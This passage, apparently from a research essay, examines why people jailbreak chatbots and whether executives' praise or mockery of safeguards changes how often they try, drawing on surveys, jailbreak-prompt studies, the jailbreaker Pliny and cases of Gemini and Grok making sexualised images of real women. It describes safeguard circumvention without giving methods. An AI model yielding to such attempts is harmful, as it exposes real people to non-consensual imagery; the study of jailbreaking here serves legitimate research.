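Later studies describe people with more specific aims. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) collects conversations with a humanlike chatbot that its users had posted on a Korean forum. Some users had tried to start sexual conversations, and others had tried to "tame" the chatbot. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) discusses people who jailbreak suspected bots on social media to expose them. These people object to whoever runs the account, so they have little reason to care what the model's maker thinks of safeguards.

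Other users jailbreak models to get pictures. In December 2025 the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2025), citing WIRED, described a Reddit community where people exchanged ways to make Google's Gemini produce images of real women in bikinis. The report appeared a week before Elon Musk posted his own bikini picture, so some people were already trying to make such images with a rival's model without needing his encouragement.

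People who jailbreak models also respond to their peers. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) is based on interviews with researchers who study red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A common reason they took up the subject was seeing ordinary users get past a chatbot's safeguards and share the conversations online.

### What people do after a refusal

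The best figures on ordinary users come from a British survey by Grosse and Ebert (2025), *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. In June and July 2024, they questioned 906 adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. They asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task and, if so, whether the person had tried to make it comply anyway. This is a broad definition of jailbreaking, since rewording a request could count.

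The survey reports answers from 834 people. Chatbots had refused requests from 351 of them, and 231 had tried to get around a refusal. Those 231 were 28% of the whole group and about two-thirds of the people who had been refused. They gave three reasons about equally often: entertainment, exploring the chatbot's limits and wanting specific information. Only two people added other reasons. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

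Neither mentioned a company or its leaders. But the survey did not ask about them, and people may not notice or remember that an executive's remark made them more willing to try jailbreaking a model.

The two-thirds figure matters because executives who praise safeguards often run companies with strict ones. Suppose a company tightens its filters, and the share of users who have met a refusal rises from 20% to 40%. If two-thirds of those users still try to get past the refusal, the share of all users who have tried would rise from about 13% to 27%, even if none of them had heard the chief executive speak. A fair test of the effect of praise would therefore compare users who met the same number of refusals.

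Users of other platforms respond to filters with similar persistence. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) examined 12,612 messages from 94 users of the gaming platform. These users changed their wording to get past the chat filter and gradually became better at it. The researchers chose them because the filter had already blocked their messages, so the study cannot show how many people give up after one blocked message.

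### What provokes a well-known jailbreaker

One of the best-known jailbreakers uses the pseudonym Pliny. When VentureBeat asked about motives, Pliny replied, "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something." Pliny also described each new jailbreak as a personal victory over a company's resources and researchers, and hoped to convince people that filters were largely futile.

This sounds like someone who would take an executive's boast as a dare, but Pliny did not mention one. People are also told that they can't do something when a chatbot refuses a request, and Pliny would meet refusals however modestly the company described its safeguards. Pliny also talked about "freedom of information", which resembles Musk's complaints about censorship. People with that view might welcome an executive who mocks safeguards and still attack the ones that remain.

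Prizes do not always attract people who jailbreak models. According to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the notes to a podcast interview, Pliny chose not to compete for a $30,000 bounty connected with Anthropic's 2025 challenge. Pliny and a colleague, John V, complained of software bugs, faulty judging and changing rules, and wanted the challenge data made public. Their group of 28 hackers refuses work if it cannot publish the data. They also call guardrails "security theater", so a company's pride in its filters probably irritates them more than it impresses them.

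Fear of punishment does not seem to have discouraged Pliny either. Pliny told VentureBeat that AI companies had warned Pliny but never imposed a ban, and that those in contact had been "quite impressed". But interviews are a poor test of deterrence, because people who stopped jailbreaking after a warning have little reason to give interviews.

### New models and new places to share

New models are a much more obvious trigger than executives' remarks. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, and Pliny posted a jailbreak for it four hours later. By August 2025, according to Dataconomy (2025), Pliny had broken nearly every major OpenAI release of the previous 18 months within hours or days. The Stack reported that Pliny also claimed to have jailbroken an Alibaba model the day after its release.

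Someone who attacks almost every new model evidently does not need to be provoked. But companies often boast about a model's safeguards when they launch it, so it can be hard to tell whether an attacker is responding to the launch or the boast. The response to a remark an executive made between launches would be better evidence of whether such remarks provoke attacks.

The main historical study of how jailbreaks spread, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), also found a connection with releases. It covers 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Their average length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. Users may have been adapting to better safeguards. But length does not measure how many people were trying to jailbreak models, and the study did not compare the peaks with executives' statements.

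New kinds of jailbreak prompt usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord, a chat service with many private groups, and reached websites that collect prompts an average of about 23 days later. One group of similar prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users asked others not to share it in case companies noticed. Counting public posts could therefore date the first response to an executive's remark months too late.

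More recent evidence is less complete. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) covers 198 distinct prompts gathered between January and May 2025. Discord supplied 43% of them, Reddit 31%, the code-sharing site GitHub 18% and security forums 8%. The researchers did not track how the prompts spread over time, so we cannot tell from the study whether the 23-day delay has changed. They also left out the prompt websites, which supplied most new jailbreaks in late 2023.

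Reddit's main jailbreaking community had about 13,500 members in Shen and colleagues' data and more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). ChatGPT also became much more popular in those years, so the growth does not show that a larger share of its users were interested in jailbreaks. Some members moved to Discord, where their posts will be harder for outsiders to count.

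### Would mockery encourage people or bore them?

An executive's attitude could plausibly push the number of attempts in either direction.

| Executive's signal | Why attempts might rise | Why attempts might fall |
|---|---|---|
| Mocks safeguards | People expect neither a ban nor disapproval | Beating a rule that its owner laughs at is no achievement |
| Praises safeguards | People take the praise as a dare | People expect the company to catch and punish them |

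No published study has tested these predictions on people who jailbreak AI models. The available observations fit some predictions better than others, but each observation has competing explanations.

The surge in requests to Grok after Musk's joke fits the idea that mockery encourages people, although a new image tool could also explain the surge. The slurs that users posted to test Twitter's limits after he bought it fit the idea too. 4chan users had urged people to spread those slurs. But neither case is much evidence about jailbreaking, because Twitter's users wrote the slurs themselves and Grok reportedly granted most plain requests to undress someone.

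There is little sign that executives' mockery of safeguards makes jailbreakers lose interest. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* links to 404 Media's report on people who were trying to get past Grok's limits despite its owner's attitude to safeguards. It also quotes WIRED, which examined about 1,200 links to images and videos from Grok's separate app and found sexual videos far more explicit than the pictures on X. People who want such material will keep probing as long as any limit blocks them. Hobbyists looking for a challenge might prefer a stricter model, but nobody has compared how many of them attack strict and permissive models.

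The complaint about Altman is the best evidence that an executive's confidence can provoke people, and Pliny's dislike of being told no makes the idea more plausible, but both examples concern unusually committed people. The evidence that praise deters anyone is even weaker, partly because people who were deterred would leave almost no record of it.

Praise might make casual users more cautious and, at the same time, make hobbyists more determined. In Shen and colleagues' data, 632 of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once, while 28 accounts shared them over more than 100 days, averaging about nine prompts each. A combined total could stay flat even if both groups reacted strongly.

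The few committed jailbreakers also have a disproportionate effect, because other people can copy the jailbreaks they publish. If an executive's boast provoked one expert into finding a new method, and the expert published it, the model could grant a larger share of forbidden requests from thousands of users who had never heard the boast.

### Comparing attempts with dates

Researchers would need a record of jailbreak attempts over time to separate the effect of an executive's remark from that of a model release. The closest thing so far is *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), which analysed chatbot conversations from six collections. Only one collection was large enough and covered enough months to show a trend.

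The toxicity of users' messages in that collection stayed roughly level, while the toxicity of the chatbot's replies fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower. In a random pair of replies, one from that month and one from earlier, the later reply was about 22 percentage points less likely to be the more toxic of the two. Creo and colleagues attribute the fall to a model update. If they are right, the company made the chatbot safer without users behaving any better.

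The level trend is weak evidence that executives' remarks did not cause large, lasting changes in users' behaviour. Creo and colleagues measured whether messages were toxic, not whether users were trying to break a rule, so they could have counted an insult as an attempted jailbreak and missed a polite request for dangerous instructions. They also sampled preset numbers of toxic and ordinary conversations, so their data are unsuitable for estimating how many people attempted jailbreaks. A reaction that lasted only a few days might not show up in the monthly figures, and they did not mark the dates of any executive's statements.

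Altman's promise of erotica on 14 October 2025 would make a better test, because OpenAI did not launch the feature. Reddit's jailbreaking community stayed open for another nine weeks. Shen and colleagues collected earlier posts from public archives. If those archives also kept the later posts, outsiders could count how often people sought erotica from ChatGPT before and after the promise. They could compare this with requests for erotica from other companies' models, and exclude the days around new releases.

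Researchers cannot use the same forum to study how jailbreakers reacted to Musk's bikini picture, because Reddit closed it about two weeks earlier. On 14 January 2026, X announced its wider block on undressing real people. From the next day, its terms also prohibited jailbreaking and allowed it to close offenders' accounts. If jailbreak attempts on X fell that week, researchers could not tell from the number alone whether users feared a ban or had found that their requests no longer worked.
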